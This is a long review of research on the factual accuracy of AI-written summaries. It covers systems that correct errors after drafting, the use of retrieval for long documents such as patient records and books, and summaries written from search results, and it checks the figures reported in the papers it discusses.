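As an invented example, suppose the context alone gives Oxfordshire a probability of 0.6 and Cambridgeshire 0.4, while the retrieved fact gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If λ is 0.3, Cambridgeshire wins by 0.75 to 0.25. If λ is 0.9, Oxfordshire wins by 0.55 to 0.45, so the model can retrieve the right fact and still write the wrong name.

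It can be hard for a stored fact to override what a model has learned. When Verga and colleagues changed the facts in a model's memory to contradict its training text, the model gave the new answer to only 30% of the questions. Adding new facts that did not contradict that text worked better, raising accuracy on one set of questions from 38.7% to 48.0%.

### What the revision changed

Any model that refills blanks may change a summary, so Dong and colleagues also had a version of T5 refill them without a fact memory. The first column of figures below gives the percentage of place names in the generated summaries that match the reference. It covers articles whose reference summary includes a name that the article doesn't.

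| | Match the reference | Appear in the article | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5's draft | 68.72% | 73.85% | 22.84 |
| Refilled by T5, no facts | 68.73% | 74.21% | 21.32 |
| Refilled by FILM | 73.40% | 73.15% | 21.32 |

FILM's gain of 4.7 percentage points is much better evidence that retrieved facts help than the first experiment's result, because refilling without facts changed almost nothing. However, FILM and T5 are different models with different training, so the memory may not explain the whole difference. Matching the reference is also an imperfect measure of truth, since a summary with "Wimblington" where the journalist wrote "Cambridgeshire" counts as wrong.

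FILM's lower FactCC score could be the usual penalty for true information from outside the source, but the reported scores don't support that explanation. T5's refill used no outside facts and kept more names from the article than the draft had, yet it fell to exactly the same score. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error, but neither would be evidence that added facts lowered FILM's score.

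In another test, Dong and colleagues blanked out the places in the journalists' own summaries. FILM restored 77.5% of the places that the article didn't mention, and T5 restored 73.1% without retrieved facts. A model using only the article and its training could therefore restore most of the places that FILM got right. For places that the article did mention, FILM did worse than T5, restoring 67.2% against 71.2%.

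The results on CNN/DailyMail were weaker. When the reference summary named a place that was not in the article, FILM raised the share of matches only from 29.58% to 30.31%, and across all the articles tested it lowered the share slightly.

Three annotators also compared 96 summaries before and after FILM's revision, using search engines when the article didn't settle the matter. On average, they preferred the revised names in 26.7% of cases and the original ones in 22.3%, so the revision made about five summaries worse for every six it improved. They judged both good in 17.7% of cases and both bad in 31.3%. The 4.4-point gap between revised and original is about four summaries. If the revisions made no difference on average, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time.

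The revision clearly made the names of people and organisations less accurate. The share of correct organisation names fell from 66.80% to 50.08% when the article didn't mention the organisation, and from 73.96% to 55.50% when it did. The falls for people were smaller, from 79.95% to 76.07% for those not mentioned and from 79.80% to 72.63% for those mentioned. Dong and colleagues suggest that Wikidata covers these names less well or that the relevant facts are harder to identify. Both explanations are plausible. Unlike a village, which has one county, a politician has links to dozens of people and organisations, and many of them would fit the same blank.

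Dong and colleagues conclude in the published abstract that outside knowledge can improve factuality without just making summaries more extractive. The results support this for places in XSum, but the improvement is small, and the method made the other common types of name worse. One weakness is that the system blanks out every name of the chosen type, including the correct ones. If three quarters of the names are already right, then for most blanks FILM can only restore a correct name or introduce an error.

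### Taking the right name from the article

*Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) presents RFEC, a system that checks whether a name is wrong before replacing it. RFEC takes replacements only from the article, so it aims to make the summary faithful to that article.

For each sentence of the summary, RFEC retrieves the two article sentences that share the most wording with it. A version of BERT takes the summary and these sentences as input and estimates the probability that each name or number in the summary is an error. If the probability is above 0.5, the system scores every name in the retrieved sentences as a replacement. It substitutes the highest-scoring name if its score is also above 0.5, and otherwise makes no change.

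One article reports that the singer David Crosby hit a jogger with his car, and quotes Don Clotworthy, a police spokesman. If a summary says Clotworthy hit the jogger, it can be corrected by replacing his name with Crosby's, which is in the article. RFEC couldn't have changed "Oxfordshire" to "Cambridgeshire" in the summary of the Plasgran fire, because the article doesn't name the county. It could have used "Wimblington" instead, which would be both faithful to the article and true.

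Lee, Park and colleagues made training data by swapping a wrong name into correct summaries. RFEC was right 91% of the time on new summaries with this kind of artificial error, but did far worse on 503 summaries from real systems. The researchers also tested BART, which rewrites the whole summary.

| | Wrong summaries fixed (of 62) | Correct summaries spoiled (of 441) |
|---|---|---|
| RFEC | 7 | 2 |
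| BART, reading the retrieved sentences | 8 | 2 |
| BART, reading the whole article | 9 | 7 |

Many real errors aren't simply one name swapped for another. In one summary, a man shot himself "on Raymond", apparently because the article mentions the television series *Everybody Loves Raymond*. According to the article, he was on the front porch. RFEC recognised the error but couldn't correct it, because its candidate replacements were all names and "front porch" isn't one.

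### Drafting, searching, checking and revising

Large language models can rewrite any part of a sentence, so newer correction systems aren't limited to names. Most of them follow the same loop.

1. A model writes a draft.
2. It splits the draft into claims, or writes a question that would test each one.
3. The system looks for evidence on each claim, in the source document, in a reference work or on the web.
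4. A model compares each claim with the evidence.
5. A model rewrites or deletes the claims that fail, and the system may then check the result again.

In step 3, evidence from the source can make a summary more faithful, while evidence from the web can make it more factual.

Two widely used versions are RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision) and Chain-of-Verification, or CoVe. According to the survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), RARR revises unsupported claims while trying to preserve the author's meaning. CoVe answers its test questions separately, so that the draft's wording influences the answers less. In its original form, CoVe relies on the model's own memory, so the model may repeat its mistake.

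Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025), in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, ran both loops with GPT-4o mini on 819 news summaries, some correct and some with small planted errors, and varied the source of the evidence. The table gives RARR's results. A language model graded factuality from 0 to 100, and an NLI model estimated the probability that the revised summary contradicted the correct one.

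| Evidence for RARR | Factuality | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own memory | 62 | 40% |
| Bing snippets | 60 | 35% |
| Google snippets | 56 | 32% |
| DuckDuckGo snippets | 49 | 40% |
| The original article | 67 | 19% |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that effective correction needs external search, but their results for RARR are more mixed. Bing and Google reduced contradictions, but corrections based on any of the three search engines scored lower on factuality than corrections based on the model's memory. Full web pages scored 50 or 51 on factuality, no better than snippets, and often brought in irrelevant passages.

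The original article was clearly the best evidence, as expected, because the planted errors change something it states. The experiment therefore shows little about extrinsic additions, such as a missing county, which require outside evidence.

Vladika and colleagues' human evaluation gives a rough idea of how well each system fixed errors, though they don't report how many it fixed. They showed 25 students ten summaries that had each originally contained an error. After RARR revised the summaries using Bing, 45% of the ratings said the summary supported the correct version, 15% said it contradicted it, and the rest were in between. For CoVe, 31% said it supported the correct version and 32% said it contradicted it.

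CoVe's weakness was adding too much information. One faulty summary described the failed media company Ozy as "triumphant" and "thriving". RARR changed these words to "ailing" and "struggling" and otherwise kept close to the original. CoVe also corrected the description of the company's fortunes, but added the founder's name and the chairman's resignation. It then wrote that there was no information about the founder's arrest, although it had reported the arrest two sentences earlier.

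### A cautious checker and an eager one

In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) tried to prevent unnecessary edits. Their system gathers evidence from the article, Wikipedia and a web search. Two models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat, each rate how strongly the evidence contradicts a claim, from 0 to 1, and the system revises the claim only if the average is above 0.5. If one model gives 0.9 and the other 0, the average is 0.45 and the system leaves the claim unchanged.

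On 100 summaries from the same dataset, the system left all 43 correct ones and nearly all of the 57 wrong ones unchanged. The wrong summaries' factuality score rose from 67 to 69, and the average probability that they entailed the correct summary rose from 21% to 25%, which is about what two or three successful corrections would produce. When Xie and Ni used Llama 3.3 to extract the claims and write the revisions, the system made no edits at all.

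Xie and Ni compare their overall factuality score of 82 with the 60 that Vladika and colleagues reported for RARR with Bing. But uncorrected summaries already scored 81 in Xie and Ni's test, so the two sets of scores are evidently not on the same scale. Xie and Ni also report that human ratings of reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5 on 50 summaries. Even if every improved summary went from the lowest mark to the highest, at least five would have had to improve to raise the average that much, which is hard to reconcile with so few edits.

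*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) uses RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers and summaries in which people have marked the unsupported passages. One model picked out 916 texts as faulty, including 204 summaries. A second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, then checked each claim in those texts against the source.

Qwen flagged 1,035 of the 1,206 claims that people had marked as unsupported (86%), but it also flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 claims they had not marked (27%). Most of the flagged claims were sound because sound claims were so much more common.

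The researchers compared ways of dealing with the flagged claims, including deleting and rewriting them. For the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", the source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both, while rewriting kept "She could face 15 years in prison". Among the 204 summaries, the share that a model judge considered faulty fell from 88.7% to 40.7% with deletion and to 47.5% with rewriting. These figures are more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size, because the same judge found fault with 74.4% of the texts that human annotators had marked as clean.

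The first model wrongly flagged 176 such clean texts, and the system edited 83.5% of them. Deletion removed about a quarter of their wording on average, and rewriting removed about a tenth. Losing a true sentence doesn't make a summary false, but it may remove a qualification the reader needed, and a metric that counts only unsupported claims doesn't measure that loss.

In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (Lee, Li and Ouyang, 2025), language models checked summaries against the article and edited them for up to five rounds. Llama 3.3 had a reported "editing success rate" of over 98%, but this counts every faulty summary the model changed, whether or not it fixed the errors. Automatic faithfulness scores improved, but on one dataset the edited summaries shared fewer words with human corrections than the unedited ones did (ROUGE-1 of 0.709, down from 0.759),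 so the model probably changed more than it needed to.

### When correction does more harm than good

If e is the share of summaries with an error, r the share of those that a system fixes, and d the share of correct summaries that it spoils, the net reduction in faulty summaries is

e · r − (1 − e) · d

RFEC fixed 7 of 62 faulty summaries (11.3%) and spoiled 2 of 441 correct ones (0.45%), which reduced the number of faulty summaries from 62 to 57. At the same rates, it would do more harm than good if fewer than about 4% of the summaries had errors. For a BART corrector that reads the whole article, this break-even point is about 10%. The more accurate the summariser, the fewer correct summaries its corrector can spoil before the harm outweighs the benefit. The best model in Vectara's ranking from late 2025 had a hallucination rate of 3.3%, which is below both break-even points.

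Evidence from other kinds of text suggests that current correctors still damage a good deal of correct text. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of 160 cases found 15 correct claims that the checker had wrongly rejected and the system had then rewritten into errors. Corrections had also introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors left in the final answers. *CLFEC* (2026) tested correctors on professional writing in Chinese. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a retrieval-based corrector made 1.15 edits per 100 characters of error-free text, although even the texts with the most errors needed only 0.72. A corrector in which the model worked as an agent made 0.39 unnecessary edits per 100 characters, about 64% fewer than the 1.09 made by another retrieval-based corrector.

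Another way to limit the damage is to repair only the summaries that most need it. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) tests this on summaries that are out of date because their source has changed. The system blanks out the stale words and refills them, much as FILM did with place names. On DialogSum, a set of conversations, repairing the riskiest quarter of the summaries gave an AlignScore of 0.879, while repairing all of them gave 0.858. On StreamSum, repairing everything was better, with 0.690 against 0.586. The DialogSum drafts probably had fewer errors, so more of the repairs were unnecessary.

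## Does retrieving passages from a long document keep its summary accurate?

Correction works best when the system can consult the original text, but some originals are too long for a model to use well. One in five patients admitted to hospital has a record as long as *Moby Dick*, about 206,000 words, according to *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*. For a source this long, a system can use retrieval to choose which parts the model reads. This adds no outside knowledge, but a summary can agree with every retrieved passage and still misrepresent the document.

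*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a synthetic patient history. On 13 December a doctor stops the blood thinner Coumadin because the site of a tube might bleed. An entry six days later shows the patient back on it. A summariser that retrieves only the first entry will wrongly report that the patient is off Coumadin, even though everything it retrieved supports that claim.

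### Four ways to handle a long document

The simplest design is to put the whole document in the prompt and ask for a summary. No passage is missing, so errors come from how the model uses the text. Models often use information in the middle of a long input less than information near either end, a weakness researchers call "lost in the middle".

Truncation keeps as much text as fits, usually from the beginning, and discards the rest. For a patient record, keeping the latest entries makes more sense. The error is easy to predict because the summary can't include anything from the discarded text.

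A retrieval-based summariser splits the document into chunks and writes the summary part by part. For each part, it forms a query from a heading, a question or the text it has just written, then writes from the chunks that match the query most closely. The search may return a passage that is unclear on its own, such as "the dose was doubled" without the name of the drug. It may also miss a passage, and the more passages a statement depends on, the more likely it is that at least one will be missing. If the search finds each necessary passage with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all of three only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

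In hierarchical merging, the model summarises every chunk of the document, joins neighbouring summaries, summarises those, and repeats this until one summary remains. A document of 156,000 tokens, cut into chunks of 8,000, gives 20 summaries. If each is 1,000 tokens long, they fill three more chunks, and the summaries of those go into a final merge. If each of these three rounds kept 80% of the important facts, 51% would reach the final summary. The model also treats mistakes from the first round as source text in later rounds, and has no way to check them. Links between distant events are especially easy to lose. *AgentEHR* (2026) argues that condensing a patient's history in one direction cuts such links, because the model can't predict early on what will matter later.

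### RetroSum, an early case

*Document-Level Abstractive Summarization* (Raposo, Raposo and Carmo, 2022) introduces RetroSum, a retrieval-based summariser for scientific papers (unrelated to the method of the same name in *AgentEHR*). The summariser adapts RETRO, a language model that looks up text as it writes, and works in four steps.

1. It splits the paper into chunks of 64 tokens and turns each into a vector.
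2. It starts from the paper's title and writes the abstract one chunk at a time.
3. It uses the chunks it has written as queries, and finds the two closest chunks of the paper for each.
4. It attends to those chunks as it continues.

The model can summarise a document of any length because it never has to hold the whole document in memory. But it uses its own words as search queries, so if the opening of the summary goes off the subject, the model will search for the wrong passages.

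Raposo and colleagues had the time and computing power to train on only 5% of their dataset, about 10,000 papers. RetroSum scored 31.96 on ROUGE-1, compared with 31.32 for the same model without retrieval, which received only each paper's title. LongT5, which received the first 4,096 tokens, scored 39.55 after training on the same subset. Truncation therefore scored much higher than retrieval, although RetroSum also used its underlying model, T5, in a way T5 was not originally trained for.

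The gain of 0.64 suggests that little of the retrieved text reached the abstracts, and the printed examples are consistent with this. For a paper on multiplying numbers by a method from Vedic mathematics, the model without retrieval generated an abstract about "maximum code error problems". With retrieval, the abstract was about multiplication but also about "bigraphs computation", and was barely readable.

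Raposo and colleagues predict that retrieval should improve truthfulness, but they did not measure it and leave the test to future work. The paper's abstract wrongly presents this prediction as a finding, stating that the results suggest better truthfulness. According to a footnote, the abstract was generated by LED, a summarisation model.

### Merging with the source at hand

Retrieval can also repair the main weakness of hierarchical merging by giving the later rounds source passages to check against. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) tested this on 151 sets of US court documents and 194 books, each more than 100,000 tokens long. They chose passages by several methods, including a BM25 search that used each chunk's summary as the query and a trained extractive model that picked out key sentences. The merging step then received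 either the summaries with the passages as support or the passages alone.

The table gives results for the books with Llama 3.1 70B. AlignScore compares each generated summary with the book. PRISMA splits the generated summary and a human-written plot summary into atomic facts and compares them. If P is the share of the generated facts that the human summary supports, and R is the share of the human summary's facts that the generated one supports, PRISMA is 2PR / (P + R). Omissions lower R, so PRISMA penalises them, while AlignScore does not. The last column comes from checking the claims by hand for a single novel.

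| Method | AlignScore | PRISMA | Correct claims (one book) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, text cut at 128,000 tokens | 57.9 | 35.2 | 60.0% |
| Merging summaries only | 57.8 | 42.2 | 59.1% |
| Summaries with searched passages | 59.3 | 44.3 | not checked |
| Searched passages alone | 66.7 | 25.4 | not checked |
| Summaries with extracted sentences | 58.5 | 45.6 | 72.7% |
| Extracted sentences alone | 59.7 | 23.5 | 48.8% |

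Summaries made from retrieved passages alone had the highest AlignScore in the table and nearly the lowest PRISMA score. Ou and Lapata read summaries of this kind and found that they often focused on casual dialogue and scene descriptions instead of the main events. A summariser that works only from excerpts can stay close to the book's text and still miss its plot. Summaries made from extracted sentences alone also had the fewest correct claims in the hand check, although they had a higher AlignScore than plain merging. As in the stress tests of metrics on long documents, a higher score for agreement with the source didn't mean a more accurate summary.

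Keeping the summaries and adding passages as support looks better, but the evidence is thin. Adding passages found by search raised both automatic scores by about two points or less. In the hand check, extracted sentences scored 13.6 percentage points higher than plain merging, but that gap would fit 16 correct claims out of 22 versus 13, all about one novel. Ou and Lapata didn't hand-check any summary that used search. They had good reason to check only one book, since annotation cost $200 to $250 per book in an earlier study they cite.

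With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, raising the passages-only version's limit for each merge from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens increased its PRISMA score from 23.3 to 27.9. The version that kept its summaries scored 38.4 with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

### Selecting from a research paper

A research paper is much shorter than a book, and its authors have already summarised it in the abstract. For LaySummX, their entry in the 2025 lay-summary competition, Lin and Yu split the rest of each paper into 500-character chunks and used the abstract as a query to retrieve the five closest. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B the abstract and those chunks. The five chunks total about 400 words, from papers that average nearly 9,000.

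| Input | PLOS: AlignScore | PLOS: SummaC | eLife: AlignScore | eLife: SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.789 | 0.604 | 0.817 | 0.559 |
| Abstract and retrieved chunks | 0.772 | 0.597 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| Full text | 0.741 | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.465 |
| Abstract, fine-tuned | 0.796 | 0.661 | 0.810 | 0.590 |
| Abstract and retrieved chunks, fine-tuned | 0.891 | 0.833 | 0.819 | 0.541 |

Without further training, the model scored best when it read only the abstract. After fine-tuning on existing lay summaries, retrieval improved scores greatly on PLOS papers but had mixed effects on eLife papers. Lin and Yu attribute the gains to facts from the body of the paper that the abstract lacks. Closer copying may also explain some of the gains. When Lin and Yu asked the fine-tuned model for simpler language, its AlignScore on PLOS fell from 0.891 to 0.632 with the same kind of input. They didn't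 test a fine-tuned model that read the full text, so the experiment can't show whether five chunks are as good as the whole paper.

Lin and Yu examined summaries that a model judge had marked down and found that omission was the most common fault. The summaries lacked key details from the human summary, and the retrieved chunks had not supplied them. The choice of query makes such omissions likely, because searching with the abstract favours passages that resemble it and so tends to return information the model already has.

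In *Abstracts or full text?*, Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (October 2026) compared lay summaries generated from abstracts with those generated from full text, and concluded that abstracts give better summaries overall. They used two very small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and MobileLLM-Pro-1B. Working from abstracts was about five times faster and scored higher on a composite of 11 metrics for both models and both journals.

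Only three of those 11 metrics measure faithfulness. The other eight measure readability and similarity to the human summary. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored higher with the full text than with the abstract on two of the three, SummaC and FENICE. On eLife, its SummaC score was 0.991 with the full text and 0.667 with the abstract, and its FENICE scores were 0.959 and 0.714. The differences on PLOS were smaller but in the same direction. On the third metric, LongDocFACTScore, the model scored higher with abstracts, but the printed value for abstracts on PLOS is identical to the composite score to four decimal places, so it may be a copying error.

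When Evgin and colleagues fine-tuned MobileLLM-Pro on full PLOS papers, its ROUGE score was 0.085, compared with 0.405 on abstracts, which suggests that it could hardly use the long input. The results are a good reason to use abstracts when the model is tiny and the aim is readable text at low cost. They don't show that abstracts make summaries more faithful, and no expert checked the output.

### What summaries of patient records leave out

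In medicine, leaving out a fact can do as much damage as stating a false one. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, gives the example of failing to mention a drug that a patient must not take. It also warns that retrieval fails when the texts it draws on are incomplete or out of date.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected ten physicians' comments on 147 summaries produced by a tool built into the Epic record system. The tool selects certain kinds of notes, such as discharge summaries and clinic notes, and GPT-4 summarises them. It selects whole notes rather than searching for passages, but the risk of leaving out text that the summary needs is the same.

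| Comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Accurate or relevant | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Technical limits, mainly on input length | 27 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Hallucination or error | 5 |

The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and had room for only 8,192 tokens, including the summary. One physician complained that this limited a summary to two notes. But the tool also omitted facts from notes in its input. One summary failed to mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. One of the five errors was also serious. A cardiologist had assessed the narrowing of a heart valve as severe, but the summary described it as moderate.

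These are counts of comments, so they don't give error rates. They probably understate omissions, because a physician can check a suspicious statement but has to know the record to notice that something is missing. Consistent with this, Kahl and colleagues cite a study of 450 clinical notes that found a higher rate of omission (3.45%) than of hallucination (1.47%).

Another study they cite, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found that 47 of 100 summaries left out clinically relevant information. It also describes a real case like the Coumadin example, in which a summary gave the final plan as follow-up tests and psychiatric recommendations. That was the plan when one doctor handed the patient to another, but the final decision was that the patient could safely go home. The model had the complete note and still used the earlier plan.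 A system that retrieved only the handover passage would make the same mistake, and checking the summary against the retrieved text would not reveal it.

In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) measured omissions on a larger scale. They had Llama 3.3 70B and a medical model, Med42, write discharge summaries from the notes of 200 hospital admissions, and compared them with the physicians' own. A third model split all the summaries into single facts and searched the notes for each one.

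Only 6,301 of the physicians' 33,522 facts (18.8%) had support in the notes. Many of the others probably record decisions made on the day of discharge, which no summariser could have found in the notes, so it is fairer to count omissions only among the 6,301 supported facts. Llama left out 4,210 of these (67%) and Med42 left out 3,601 (57%). The models also included thousands of supported facts that the physicians had not chosen, so models and physicians often disagreed about what was important. A physician's selection isn't a perfect standard, but leaving out more than half of it is a poor result for models that had every note available.

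Clinicians have judged summaries more favourably in other studies. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians compared 104 summaries with the source records and judged 97 accurate. The summaries were weaker on rare diseases and events spread over long periods. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in those written by other clinicians. The AI summary received the higher overall rating in 25 of 70 cases.

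Specifying in advance what a system should look for can reduce omissions. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that does this for patients with heart failure. It uses a fixed set of questions about the disease to extract relevant details, writes the summary from them, and links key details to the original notes. In a pilot study, physicians who relied on these summaries often finished chart-review tasks faster without losing accuracy. However, the summary could still omit a problem the questions don't cover, such as a new lump.

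Physicians can use the links to check a summary's claims, but not to find what it omits. Finding omissions requires comparing the summary with the full record. *Dual-stage and Lightweight Patient Chart Summarization for Emergency Physicians* (2025) used a model as a judge to do this for a system that selects text from the record and then summarises it. The judge checked each claim against the original record and rated the summary's completeness. Asking for a longer summary is a poor remedy for omissions. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), longer summaries seemed more complete and helpful but were not necessarily more accurate.

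### Do longer context windows make retrieval unnecessary?

If the whole document fits in a model's input, selecting passages can only remove information. This argument has become much stronger since RetroSum. Kahl and colleagues note that GPT-5.1 accepts 400,000 tokens and Llama 4 Scout 10 million. A record the length of *Moby Dick*, roughly 275,000 tokens, would fit in either. A current model would resolve most of the complaints about their tool's input limit.

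Even when a long document fits in a model's context window, the model may not use it well. The books in Ou and Lapata's test averaged 133,000 tokens, so the version that cut them at 128,000 usually read most of the text. It still scored seven points lower on PRISMA than merging did. That test used an older model, but the 2026 models tested on SciNews also fell further behind human writers on longer papers.

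The most detailed comparison comes from Akinrele and colleagues, who tested question answering rather than summarisation. They asked 1,000 questions about 100 synthetic patient histories averaging 35,000 tokens. The models were given either the whole history or a selection of at most 7,000 tokens. They report that retrieval generally did best, but two of the four models weren't a fair test of full reading. Both had context windows too small for the average history, and one produced a valid answer to only 179 questions when given the whole history. The table averages the results for the other two, Llama 3.2 3B and GLM-4 9B.

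| What the model read | Correct, one admission | Correct, several admissions | Correctly rejected a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 69.8% | 49.7% | 12.6% |
| Latest entries | 46.5% | 35.4% | 27.5% |
| Retrieved passages | 73.5% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| Retrieved passages and extracted facts | 75.6% | 49.2% | 28.3% |

Retrieval helped when the answer lay in a single hospital admission. When a question required a comparison or a trend across several admissions, reading the whole history worked as well or slightly better. Summarising a long record is closer to the second task, so these results don't show that retrieval improves coverage. Retrieval helped most clearly with questions that assumed something false about the patient. Models rejected more than one in four of these when they read retrieved passages and facts, but only about one in eight when they read the whole history.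 Keeping only the latest entries was by far the worst option for questions that had an answer.

These were small models, and the two language models that judged their answers agreed on only 79% of verdicts. In *ClinTraceBench* (2026), a larger set of clinical tasks, full reading had the highest overall accuracy, though it did not lead on every task. Retrieval was nearly as accurate and cost less. Compressed histories did worse on some tasks. They could lose the connection between a finding and its diagnosis, the kind of error to expect from repeated merging.

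Retrieval is much cheaper than merging because the model processes less text. Akinrele and colleagues' models read about a fifth of the average history, whereas merging requires the model to process every chunk at least once. The saving could decide which method a hospital can afford if it updates thousands of summaries a day, but it is hard to justify for a single court case or patient where an omission would be serious.

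A system can also keep the whole text and use selection only to direct the model's attention. *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* tested this on 15 notes in 2025. For one note, the summary of the plain text included 31 of 37 items of information, while the summary of the highlighted text included all 37. The note was only 128 words long, so the size of the context window did not cause the omissions.

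## How truthful are summaries written from search results?

Someone who types a question into an AI search tool has no particular document in mind, unlike a doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's record. The system searches a collection or the web, picks a handful of documents and has a language model summarise them. The retrieved text is therefore the source document, which makes faithfulness and evidence support the same standard. A summary can meet that standard completely and still be false, because the documents may be wrong.

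### How a faithful summary can be false

Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization*, give the example of a user who asks whether vitamin D improves the physical capabilities of elderly patients. If the search returns a page on which a supplement company claims a benefit that no trial has found, a summary that repeats the claim will be faithful to the page but false. The same is true of a summary that repeats the conclusion of an old review that later trials have overturned. If the search returns a trial on young athletes, an accurate summary of it won't answer the question.

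A one-sided set of documents is harder to notice. If three trials found a benefit and seven found none, but the search returns only the three, every sentence of the summary may be true. The reader will still get the wrong answer, and checking the claims one by one won't reveal the problem.

A faithfulness metric misses false claims that the retrieved documents support. Suppose, for illustration, that the documents support 95% of a summary's claims and that 90% of those supported claims are true. Then 85.5% of all the claims (0.95 × 0.90) are supported and true, and 9.5% are supported but false. A perfect faithfulness metric would flag only the remaining 5%, which lack support.

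### Replacing hand-picked documents with searched ones

In most research on summarising several documents at once, the model receives documents that someone has already selected, such as the studies in a medical review. Giorgi and colleagues replaced these sets with search results, a setting they call open-domain multi-document summarisation, and measured how much worse the summaries became.

They used five datasets of news, medical studies and scientific papers. For each one, they pooled all the documents into a single collection and searched it with BM25 or a dense retriever. The datasets had no search queries, so in most cases the human-written reference summary served as the query. This made the search unrealistically easy, since real users can't search with the answer. It was also easier because the collection was certain to contain every document needed. A web search would therefore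 probably cause larger losses than those in the table. The table's losses are for BM25 and models trained on each dataset, and its ROUGE score is an average of three versions of the metric.

| Dataset | Share of the right documents found | Share of retrieved documents that were right | ROUGE, hand-picked documents | Change with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-News (news) | 82% | 22% | 31.66 | −7.39 |
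| WCEP-10 (news events) | 67% | 63% | 35.50 | −1.02 |
| Multi-XScience (scientific papers) | 40% | 6% | 18.31 | −0.57 |
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 57% | 17% | 17.39 | −0.28 |
| MS² (medical reviews) | 22% | 16% | 19.66 | −0.14 |

In the last row, the MS² summaries scored almost as well when the search missed 78% of the medical studies, probably because the model wasn't reporting much of their evidence in the first place. It also received the background section of the review it was meant to reproduce, and simply copying that section scored only 0.2 points below the best summariser.

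On Multi-News, most of the loss came from retrieving too many documents. The system fetched as many documents as the largest set in the dataset contained, so nearly four in five were irrelevant. When it fetched the average number instead, 64% were relevant and the loss shrank from 7.39 points to 2.82. GPT-3.5 lost only 2.46 points with the larger number of documents, but it started from a much lower score of 23.86. Its prompt also included an instruction not to refuse, which discouraged it from reporting that the documents didn't fit the topic.

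Giorgi and colleagues then simulated different search errors by adding, removing, replacing, duplicating and reordering documents. Duplicates hardly mattered, and neither did order, except on WCEP-10. In the test that imitated a good search engine, adding irrelevant documents did more harm than removing documents. The researchers removed the documents least similar to the reference summary first, and scores barely fell until more than 60% of the documents were gone.

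They conclude that search for summarisation should favour precision, retrieving fewer documents and ensuring they are relevant. This is sound advice for raising ROUGE, but it could make a summary less truthful. A stricter search would be more likely to drop the document least like the reference summary, which may be the one trial that found no benefit.

Three annotators also compared summaries of 50 Multi-News examples. Leaving out ties, they preferred the summary of hand-picked documents to the summary of search results by 60 judgements to 23 for coverage and by 69 to 27 for informativeness. The experiment shows that imperfect search makes summaries less complete and less informative. It doesn't show whether the model also invents more, because the annotators didn't rate faithfulness and a summary could lose a comparison by accurately describing the wrong event.

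### Teaching a model to reject a document

One remedy is to train the summariser to recognise a bad search result and tell the user about it. In *Towards a Robust Retrieval-Based Summarization System*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) show what happens without such training. When they asked Flan-T5, an older model, for a summary about Peking duck and gave it a passage about ChatGPT, it copied the passage, which was faithful to the source but useless. When they asked Llama 2 about uses of ChatGPT in finance and gave it a passage about worried teachers, it announced a summary of ChatGPT's potential applications in finance, although the passage contained no material for one.

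Their test, LogicSumm, has seven scenarios. In two of them, the model receives a topic and one document, which is relevant in one scenario and irrelevant in the other. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each model responded correctly. The table gives the share of correct responses for two general models of the time and for SummRAG, the researchers' system.

| What the model receives | Right response | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 | SummRAG |
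|---|---|---|---|---|
| A topic and one document (two scenarios) | Summarise it only if it is relevant | 96% and 100% | 96% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| The user's own text | Summarise it | not judged | not judged | not judged |
| The user's text and an irrelevant document | Use only the user's text | 100% | 88% | 97% |
| The user's text and a document that agrees with it | Combine them | 100% | 100% | 100% |
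| The user's text and a document that contradicts it | Identify the conflict | 52% | 60% | 79% |
| A topic and several documents, some irrelevant | Leave out the irrelevant ones | not reported | not reported | 86% |

Even these old models could usually recognise a single irrelevant document, but they had much more trouble with contradictions. So did SummRAG, which missed about 9 of the 43 test cases.

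The results also depended heavily on the prompt. With explicit instructions, the small model Mistral 7B was right in 29% of cases in one of the topic-and-document scenarios and 100% in the other. With a worked example of step-by-step reasoning, it was right in 100% of cases in the first scenario and 19% in the second. A model would produce this pattern if it gave almost the same verdict whatever the document contained, and the prompt determined which verdict that was.

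SummRAG is a version of Mistral 7B that the researchers trained in four steps.

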